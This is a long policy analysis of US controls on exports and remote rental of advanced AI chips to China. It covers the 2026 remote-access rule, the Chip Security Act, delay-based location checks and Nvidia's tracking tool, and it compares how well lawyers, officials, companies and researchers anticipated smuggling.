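| Games company in Singapore | 300 | 4.7 million | Privately owned in Singapore |
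| Online shop in Hangzhou | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Says it runs product recommendations |
| Reseller in Dubai | 800 | 12.7 million | Has not named its customers |

The car maker rents the most chips, but they don't count. The online shop is Chinese and over the limit by itself, but it is exempt if it really uses the chips for recommendations. In that case, leaving the reseller aside, only the Beijing developer counts, and it is below the limit.

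Then a company in Shenzhen buys the games company. Nobody has moved a server or signed a new rental contract, but the operator's total rises:

(500 + 300) × 15,831 ≈ 12.7 million

The operator probably needs a license now, but it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Law firms differ too. Morrison Foerster describes a total for Chinese companies, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to a single entity. If each customer had its own limit, the Beijing developer and the games company would both be below it, but a cautious operator will add their computing power together.

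The reseller is a bigger problem. If it rents all 800 chips to one company in Shanghai, that customer alone puts the data center over the limit, because the rule covers indirect access. The operator has a contract only with the reseller. It can ask for a list of users, but the reseller has a reason to refuse, since the operator could try to take those customers for itself. If the reseller refuses, the operator would have trouble claiming it had no reason to know.

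Suppose the operator orders another 1,000 chips for the car maker. The supplier may need a license for those too, since the requirement depends on what the data center provides, not on which customer gets the new chips. The car maker could have to wait because of a Chinese tenant it doesn't know about. So Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider moving their Chinese customers to separate facilities.

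Separation would make compliance easier, but it could also help operators get around the rule. A company with ten unconnected data centers could rent the same Chinese customer 700 H100s in each and stay below the limit. The customer could not easily train one very large model across them, but it could train several smaller models or serve a finished one to millions of users.

### What an operator can see

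A data center operator knows, without investigating, the name on each customer's contract and the account that pays the bills. It also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them, so it can check the volume limit with little more than multiplication. Payments can also be revealing, for example if a firm in Singapore with five employees pays for 800 H100s with money from a company in Hong Kong.

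Latham & Watkins suggests screening customers by internet address and keeping logs of who used which machines. Logs would help an investigator later, but an internet address shows only where a user appears to be, since someone in Shanghai can connect through a server in Singapore. Even an accurate location would not show whether the rule applies, because that depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered. A Chinese company's engineers may work in Singapore, and an American company's engineer may log in from a hotel in Beijing.

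Identifying the true owner is harder, for the same reasons it is hard for exporters. Finding one ultimate parent should be easier than adding up the stakes of many listed owners under the suspended affiliates rule. But BIS also expects operators to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China and the other D:5 countries, which sounds closer to the search under the affiliates rule. A Chinese entrepreneur could also found a company in Singapore with no parent. The operator would then have to judge whether the company is really headquartered in Singapore or only registered there.

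Providers find it hardest to tell what the computing is for. Customers run their own software on rented machines, often with encrypted data, and many would leave a provider that read their files. The provider can still see how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between them. A large training run usually keeps hundreds of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a system that recommends products is busiest when people are shopping. But companies also have to train recommendation systems, and an online shop could use the same machines to train a language model at night. The provider might notice that demand no longer fell after midnight, but it would not know what the model was for.

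This makes the exemption for recommendation systems difficult to police. The exemption is sensible policy, since few people would consider shoe advertisements a military threat. But it depends on what the chips are used for, which is what operators are least able to check. A Chinese customer that wants more than 758 H100s could simply say they are for a recommendation system.

Signed statements help data centers as little as they help chip sellers. Morgan Lewis adds that Chinese customers may be unable to sign a clause accepting that US export controls apply to them, because Chinese law may conflict with it. The firm proposes that each side promise to give the other accurate information it needs to meet its own legal duties, without endorsing any country's rules. It also advises data centers to write down what they will treat as a high probability of a violation and apply that standard consistently,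 since many of their judgments will be "by their very nature, wrong".

An operator that knows everything about its own tenants still cannot see what they rent elsewhere. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental would be within the limit, and no provider would know about the others. Banks face the same problem when customers split a large cash deposit among several branches or banks, and authorities catch some of them by comparing reports. The 2024 proposal would have given Commerce a few such reports, but only about very large training runs at American providers and their resellers. The monthly reports on chips sent to the five countries will not cover a foreign operator's tenants.

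### Objections to the rule

Lawyers had raised doubts about BIS's authority before the rule appeared. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* noted questions about whether the Commerce Department could issue the rule. Anyone challenging it could use Senator McCormick's statement that BIS had no authority over remote access. BIS would presumably answer that it is regulating chips, not internet connections, and the 2018 export control law does define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use or user.

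That answer is strong for new shipments but weaker for a data center that already had Chinese tenants in November, because nothing about the chips or their use has changed. BIS may have seen this problem, since it threatened to cut off these operators' next order but did not say that continuing to serve those tenants would be illegal. The threat may be enough to make an operator stop if it needs new Nvidia chips every year or two.

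The same reasoning limits how far the rule can go. It covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that an American company buys and keeps in Virginia. Congress could close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Wiley similarly concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

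Morrison Foerster singles out the volume limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues companies should consider commenting on. It also notes that some of the rule's changes were unexpected and would affect a broad set of industries. The Commerce Department had reportedly considered showing a draft to trade groups in September, but BIS issued an interim final rule, as it had with the diffusion rule. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to act on them before existing services need a license.

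The 90-day deadline is also short for an operator that wants to comply. The operator has to identify its tenants' owners, add up their computing power, apply and wait for a decision. In early 2025, chip companies' applications to export to allies took 76 days on average. At that pace, an operator's application would have had to reach BIS by December 3, two weeks after the rule took effect. These applications may be harder to review, because they are new to the licensing officers and concern Chinese customers. If approval doesn't come in time, an operator with a three-year rental contract could have to choose between breaking the contract and risking its supply of chips.

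Even before this, operators with large Chinese tenants could not be sure that they qualified for the relief in BIS's May 2026 guidance. The relief was for "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term that BIS had not defined (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Like earlier controls, the rule puts much of the work on companies. BIS now expects "robust due diligence" from data centers, many of them foreign businesses that had never dealt with an American regulator. A big cloud company can hire investigators, but a data center with 1,000 chips and a dozen staff may find it cheaper to refuse every Chinese customer, including those whose harmless work BIS would have approved.

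The main reply is that without some control on renting, the ban on selling chips was too easy to avoid. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives much the same reason. The size of the rentals supports this argument. ByteDance alone expected to lease capacity in Malaysia several hundred times what 95 H100 servers need. A Chinese developer that could rent that much computing power lost little by being unable to own the chips.

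This is a good argument for licensing very large rentals, which are hard to hide from the operator because of their size. It is less convincing for rentals just above 12 million TPP, where a customer can split its order and a small operator has few ways to find out who is behind it. BIS could raise the limit and focus on the biggest tenants, or keep it and require operators to report large rentals so that BIS could add them up. Under the second option, cloud companies would face the reporting they resisted in 2024, and BIS would need staff to read the reports.

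## Can a chip's location be verified?

A data center operator knows where its chips are, but the company that made them usually has to take the operator's word for it or send someone to look. BIS has too few inspectors to look often. Some researchers think a chip could prove its rough location over the internet by answering a signal from a server at a known address. Congress is considering a law that could make such checks compulsory. Nvidia campaigned in 2025 against building remote controls into chips, but it now says it will require some foreign customers to run software that estimates where their chips are.

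### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the think tank FDD, lists Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster as leaders of the House bill (H.R. 3447) and Republican Tom Cotton as sponsor of the Senate bill (S. 1705). The Act would apply to chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

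As introduced, the Senate bill would have given exporters 180 days to equip these products with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. License holders would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a product was diverted, tampered with or found away from its licensed location. The department would have added stronger "secondary" protections later.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. The department would choose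 among techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law was enacted, so it could carry out the law without any chip reporting its location.

Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, pointed out that the audit option's "periodic" audits could take place on dates the operator knows in advance, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The department could fix this by requiring audits at short notice.

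In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a version of the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would first require the Commerce Department to study possible mechanisms, consult the public and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story republished by Senator Banks' office, reported in July that the Senate's main package of amendments to the defense bill would include the Chip Security Act.

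Lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November and a final text was expected in December, so the Act is not yet law as of early December 2026. If Congress adopts the committee's version this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### How a delay-based check works

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a method that relies on a feature advanced AI chips already have. Each chip contains a unique secret key, which it uses to prove that it is a genuine product. A location check would use the same key:

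1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The distance limit comes from the speed of light, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

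maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip could be much closer than that, but it could not be farther away if the signal traveled through fiber.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The nearest part of China's Hainan Island is almost 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. If someone had moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds:

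3,800 × 2 ÷ 200 = 38

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, so BIS could accept it as confirmation. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is elsewhere, because a chip in Singapore on a congested network could also take 38 milliseconds to reply. BIS would need other evidence before accusing anyone over a slow reply.

### What limits the precision?

Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. For example, a chip might be 300 km from the server but connected by 450 km of cable. The signal would spend 4.5 milliseconds traveling. If the equipment added another 3 milliseconds, the total would be 7.5, and the server could conclude only that the chip was within 750 km:

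200 × 7.5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. Placing servers close to large data centers reduces the delay, and using several servers narrows the possible area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Even so, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay.

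How precise a delay-based location check must be depends on the distance to the nearest border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a verification server there would need a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. If the equipment took one millisecond of that, only chips within 40 km of the server could pass. Singapore is far from China but only about a kilometer from the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centers. Moving a server containing AI chips across that strait may require a license, but the check would probably miss the move. The method is better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing which Southeast Asian country it is in.

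Location verification also works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. It cannot track a chip through a port or a warehouse, where smugglers have often switched labels or destinations. BIS could require each chip to respond by a certain date and investigate those that don't, but an honest operator whose data center is still waiting for electricity would miss the deadline too.

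Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who controls a landmark server or part of the network could distort the measurements. They suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing more servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. These steps would make cheating harder but not impossible.

### How do other methods compare?

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated six ways of checking location:

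| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusion on the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
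| Random requests to return a chip | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based check | High | Novel | Not invasive |

Documents are weak evidence of a chip's location because people can forge them. On-site inspections are thorough but expensive. Video is cheaper, but an operator might now be able to fake a live feed with AI. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want auditors to give staff unexpected instructions during a video tour.

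The most unusual idea is the return request, in which BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

A small sample can expose a large diversion. If an operator has secretly sent away 200 of its 1,000 chips, each request has a 20 percent chance of naming a missing one. The chance that ten requests include at least one missing chip is about:

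1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If only 20 chips are missing, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The method is better at catching a data center that is missing most of its chips than one that has secretly sold a few servers.

Avellar and Grunewald rated mailing in chips highly, but researchers at CSET found that it fell short on security. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on chip tracking with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four tests. The disagreement may be about whether consulate staff could recognize a substitute chip with a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the staff would need training and secure storage.

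Video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning also failed CSET's tests. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that GPS is much more precise than measuring delays but easier to fake.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Using so many scenarios makes the result less dependent on any single guess about prices or smuggling, but it still depends on how CSET modeled the two methods, and nobody has tested them against each other in real data centers. Feldgoise said delay-based checks had serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

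Both studies came from policy researchers, not companies that would have to operate the system. Grunewald works at IAPS, which had already recommended delay-based checks, and the method has had no large public trial, so its "high" rating is best read as a forecast.

The government has used a simpler method for chips in transit. Reuters found that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices work during transit, when a chip cannot respond to a server, but agents have to know which shipments to choose.

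None of these methods shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A perfect location check would have found nothing wrong with INF Tech's rental in Indonesia. Avellar and Grunewald also rated four ways of checking customers and their uses, including stricter identity checks and audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, and rated none above "medium".

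### What has anyone built?

Developers have tested the delay-based method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype successful but "rudimentary", and give no figures for its accuracy or false alarms. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the same demonstration in support of the Chip Security Act. The demonstration suggests that the chips already have the necessary hardware, but it doesn't show that checks would be reliable on hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries.

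Nvidia has gone further with Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it announced in December 2025. The tool mainly lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. It also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorized location, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Installing it was originally optional.

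On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. Customers will be able to use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips, and that the company would continue to check customers' sites in person. It gave no start date for the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

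The announcement shows that Nvidia considers the technology good enough to require customers to use it, but the tool still covers relatively few chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number the tool now covers. The requirement would also miss buyers who don't present themselves as foreign cloud companies, such as the alleged intermediaries in the Gatekeeper case. But the tool could have shown whether the chips of a cloud company like Megaspeed were still in Southeast Asia.

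### Is a location check a backdoor?

Nvidia published its best-known objection in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch lets someone disable a system remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that hackers could find and use either one, however good the government's reasons for wanting it.

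Nvidia was also responding to the Chinese government. On July 31, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the weaker chip it sold in China, and had cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia stood to lose sales even if the suspicion was false. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and China had a commercial reason to make buyers nervous, since it wanted them to use domestic chips.

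In its statement, Nvidia compared such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen to encrypted calls. A researcher soon showed that users could get around this access, and the project failed within a few years. The comparison fits a delay-based check poorly, because the landmark server only needs to check a signature, which requires neither a copy of the chip's secret key nor access to the customer's data. But Clipper does show that people may defeat a government control once they have the hardware.

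A location check does not have to include a kill switch, because a server that receives a suspicious reply can alert an investigator instead of turning the chip off. The check does not have to be secret either, since the manufacturer can tell customers what the software does and let outside experts examine it.

Even so, lawmakers have given Nvidia some reason to fear that one kind of control will lead to another. The original Senate bill included plans for stronger protections after location checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster now intends to propose a law that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate, and a system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If the government or a hacker could withdraw that license, this would be close to the kill switch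 that Nvidia warned about.

The more practical security concern is that any new function gives attackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could weaken the systems that depend on the chips, including those of allied countries. A flaw in software installed on every advanced chip would be serious. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the risk by giving the location software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location check would be a small addition to existing data. That answers part of the objection, but a list of the locations of the world's most powerful chips would be far more useful to spies than temperature readings.

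### Would customers, costs and old chips get in the way?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, warned that a rushed law requiring "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports. Chip makers know their customers well, so the concern deserves attention. A German hospital might reasonably dislike sending regular signals to a server run by an American company. But Nvidia has now decided it can ask foreign cloud companies to accept its software, which makes it harder to argue that customers will refuse any location check.

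Some customers might welcome location checks. When Nvidia froze server deliveries to Southeast Asia, honest data centers had no quick way to prove they were not smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund argues that reliable checks would let BIS approve more exports without allowing more diversion. This is plausible, but customers would benefit only if BIS offered faster licenses or fewer restrictions in return.

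Cost looks like a weak objection to the checks themselves. Avellar and Grunewald, citing earlier IAPS research, estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, compared with about $28,000 for a chip in the Thai smuggling case. These are supporters' estimates, but even costs ten times higher would be small compared with the price of the chips.

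Investigating failed checks could cost more. If one percent of a million chips failed a check by mistake, BIS would receive 10,000 false alerts. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023. Many alerts would come from the same data centers, so BIS would not need 10,000 visits, but it might still spend much of its time investigating false alerts caused by slow networks and unplugged servers.

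Chips already in use are harder to verify. IAPS considers a software-only solution feasible, and the H100 prototype suggests that manufacturers would not have to redesign every model. But an owner who has already diverted a chip has no reason to install an update. The committee's version of the Act applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered product, so it could apply to an old chip that its owner resells abroad. A legitimate reseller would have to arrange a check or an audit, but a smuggler would probably ignore the rule. Location checks would therefore become useful gradually, as data centers replaced older chips.

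The argument over feasibility has changed most. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that he also said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's decision two and a half weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it much more believable.

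The association could still be right that other manufacturers are less prepared, or that the technology will produce too many errors at scale. Trade associations wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, since companies could refuse to deploy the technology and then object that nobody had deployed it. Some technology companies have publicly supported the bill, but at least one, GeoComply, sells location checks and could gain customers from it.

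Nvidia is best placed to settle the question because it can compare the software's location estimates with what its staff find at customers' sites. If it published the error rates for the 100,000 chips already covered, the Commerce Department would have much better evidence for choosing between remote checks and audits.

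## Which kinds of experience exposed which weaknesses?

Nvidia knows better than any outsider how well its location software works, but it also earns money from sales that the software might stop. Most practitioners likewise understand the rules better than the reader does, and they often gain or lose from them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Arguments are hard to judge without technical knowledge, although a reader can notice when one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back. Credentials show that other experts once approved of someone's training or work. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which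 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to report widespread smuggling if it is happening as if it is not. If a second, equally reliable expert investigates separately and agrees, the two reports together are nine times as likely (3 × 3) if smuggling is widespread. If the second expert would repeat the first report whether or not it is true, the ratio stays at three. In June 2023, for example, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, passed on press reports that 40,000 to 50,000 smuggled chips were already in China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls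 Update* later gave the same figure in a passage citing CNAS, so a reader who saw both had seen only one estimate. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a forecast that only specialists can assess today, such as the date of an eclipse, may later become something anyone can check.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a job, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about it with people who do it. One of its examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northwest England, whose land was radioactive after Chernobyl. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on their hills, and in some respects they knew more than the government scientists who were reluctant to listen to them. In export control, a compliance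 officer who traces shareholders every week has contributory expertise in ownership checks, and a researcher who has interviewed many such officers has interactional expertise. The officer may have neither kind of expertise about China's military.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Each row below starts with a weakness that someone in the group described publicly on a known date or, in Nvidia's case, revealed by designing a product around it.

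| Group | Weakness it saw early | Dated statement | What happened later | What it missed or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Announcing the end of a rule does not remove it | Reed Smith, May 2025: BIS has only stated an "intent to rescind" the diffusion rule | The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026 | Gibson Dunn had told clients to prepare for the rule, which BIS never enforced |
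| Former licensing officials | BIS cannot see most shipments between other countries | Matt Borman, 2025: BIS needs data on what leaves third countries | Prosecutors described servers reaching China through Southeast Asia | Alan Estevez told The Wire China in June 2026 that smuggling was "a little drip" |
| Enforcement agents | BIS has too few people to check on chips abroad | David Peters, February 2026: the bureau needs more money and staff | A month later, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had prepared dummy servers for a Commerce inspection | In 2024 BIS had one officer in Southeast Asia and no data-sharing partner there |
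| Chip designers | A chip can meet the limits and still train large models | Nvidia, from late 2022: makes the A800 and H800 for China | BIS changed the limits in October 2023 | Nvidia played down smuggling for most of 2025 |
| Factories | A packager has to vouch for a chip it has not finished | Semiconductor Industry Association, March 2025: the attestation comes too early | BIS narrowed the packager route in November 2026 | TSMC had made dies for Huawei's chips, as an outside research firm discovered |
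| Cloud operators | A provider may not know its resellers' customers | Cloud companies' comments on the January 2024 proposal | The November 2026 rule covers indirect rentals, but resellers can still refuse to name customers | Oracle's Ken Glueck dismissed concerns about smuggling in 2025 |
| Outside policy researchers | Chinese companies were smuggling and renting restricted chips | CNAS, June 2023 | Prosecutors announced large cases from late 2025, and BIS restricted rentals in November 2026 | Their forecast of the scale was probably too low |

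CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* sorts the gaps in the early controls into three kinds: technical criteria that companies could easily work around, legal trade just below the thresholds, and smuggling. People usually noticed the gaps closest to their own work. Chip engineers understood the technical criteria, and cloud companies knew how much computing power they were legally renting to Chinese customers. But the company whose chips smugglers wanted was slow to acknowledge the smuggling, while researchers with no commercial stake wrote about it early.

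### Lawyers and the published text

Lawyers' warnings were most reliable when they were about what the regulations said on a given day. Anyone could check Reed Smith's reading of the May 2025 announcement against the regulations, so the firm's interest in selling advice gives little reason to doubt it.

Their policy forecasts are harder to judge. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, a legal article that followed the May 2025 announcement, said it was too soon to rule out tighter restrictions. BIS did tighten the rules 18 months later, but an undated forecast that something might happen can hardly be wrong. It also gives clients a reason to keep paying for advice. In a client alert, Jenner & Block took more of a risk by suggesting that new restrictions might be used to fight chip smuggling and gain leverage in trade talks. Both suggestions held up well. The license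 requirement for five more countries was a response to smuggling, and the government suspended the affiliates rule as part of its truce with China.

Lawyers described one weakness, the reliance on companies to police themselves, without warning about it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reported that BIS was now concentrating on helping companies monitor themselves and comply with existing rules. In December 2026, McGuire saw the Nvidia hearings as evidence of a "massive compliance failure" and of the danger in leaving enforcement to private companies. Lawyers who design compliance programs may find it harder than most to conclude that such programs are not enough.

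### Nvidia and its own chips

Nvidia's engineers were best placed to see the flaw in the 2022 limits. The limits covered how fast chips exchange data with one another, and CSET explains that Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay below that threshold. BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 it dropped the data-speed threshold.

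Nvidia had followed the rules, but it was selling products that depended on the flaw, so it had no commercial reason to point it out. Experts with a commercial interest are often suspected of exaggerating their complaints, but they may also keep quiet about weaknesses that benefit them. Someone who reads only their public comments will miss those weaknesses.

Nvidia's technical knowledge was of little use on smuggling, because designing a processor doesn't teach anyone who is buying servers from a distributor in Singapore. Nvidia still spoke confidently about smuggling, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, didn't acknowledge it until December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

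*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports his defense that Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. If those letters contain warnings about particular customers, it will be hard to blame Nvidia's earlier statements on a lack of information.

### Early warnings from outside the trade

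The June 2023 article from CNAS said that blacklisted Chinese organizations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental, the two routes that would later cause the most trouble. A month later, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) said that anyone could buy banned Nvidia chips on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, or rent A100s from Alibaba's cloud at competitive prices. It proposed that the Commerce Department check selected buyers.

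Two longer studies followed in October. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, examined possible routes, quantities and countermeasures for the think tank IAPS. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) argued that smuggling "should not come as a surprise" because China had a long history of diverting American technology and demand for the chips was high.

The researchers needed only interactional expertise for this, not experience of shipping servers. They could look at advertisements, read the news and infer that people would smuggle a valuable product they could not buy legally. They also had no chip sales to protect.

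Their numbers were less accurate. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission to BIS, estimated that by 2025 smugglers might be able to bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if enforcement did not change much. It recommended a registry of chips and random inspections. The front company in the Super Micro case allegedly bought about 89,300 chips over two years, or roughly 45,000 a year, which would fit the forecast even if all of them reached China. But the later estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 works out at about 225,000 a year:

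450,000 ÷ 2 = 225,000

If that estimate is right, the researchers recognized the danger early but expected much less of it.

The number of publications also makes their agreement look stronger than it was. By Goldman's reasoning, the four papers are closer to a single opinion than to four separate ones, because the later papers drew on the earlier ones. Erich Grunewald co-wrote the IAPS study and the CNAS paper that built on it, and the estimate in the submission to BIS came from that CNAS paper. Grunewald and Tim Fist then updated that work in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

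Researchers have interests too, because smuggling creates demand for their work and for remedies they have recommended, such as location checks. CNAS says that it does not lobby and that it names its donors every year, which helps readers look for conflicts of interest but does not rule them out.

Another CNAS article has held up less well. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (October 2023), published four months after the warning about rented chips, called the chip ban "too blunt an instrument" to work in the long run and offered the cloud as the solution in its title. That idea has some merit because providers can cut customers off, but in 2023 cloud companies had no general duty to find out who their customers were.

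### Former officials on opposite sides

Even people who have run export controls disagree about basic matters. Chip companies argue that losing Chinese sales leaves them less money for research, and that the controls push China to develop its own technology faster. Borman saw "validity to both perspectives" when asked about these arguments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Data Tools, Chip Controls Have Proven Partly Successful*. Estevez told The Wire China that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. He also called it "specious" to claim that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology.

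They also disagree about the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire thinks it would strengthen American policy, partly because it would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Estevez dislikes it because he thinks a blanket American rule would leave no room to negotiate with allies. He spent much of his time in office persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls, which gives him experience McGuire may lack but also a reason to prefer negotiation.

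Government experience has not made people good at predicting BIS's decisions either. In August 2025, a former BIS official suggested that Malaysia's new permit requirement for shipments of American AI chips could lead Washington to exempt the country from upcoming rules (Export Compliance Daily, *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs*, 2025). Fifteen months later, BIS put Malaysia on its list of five countries that need licenses.

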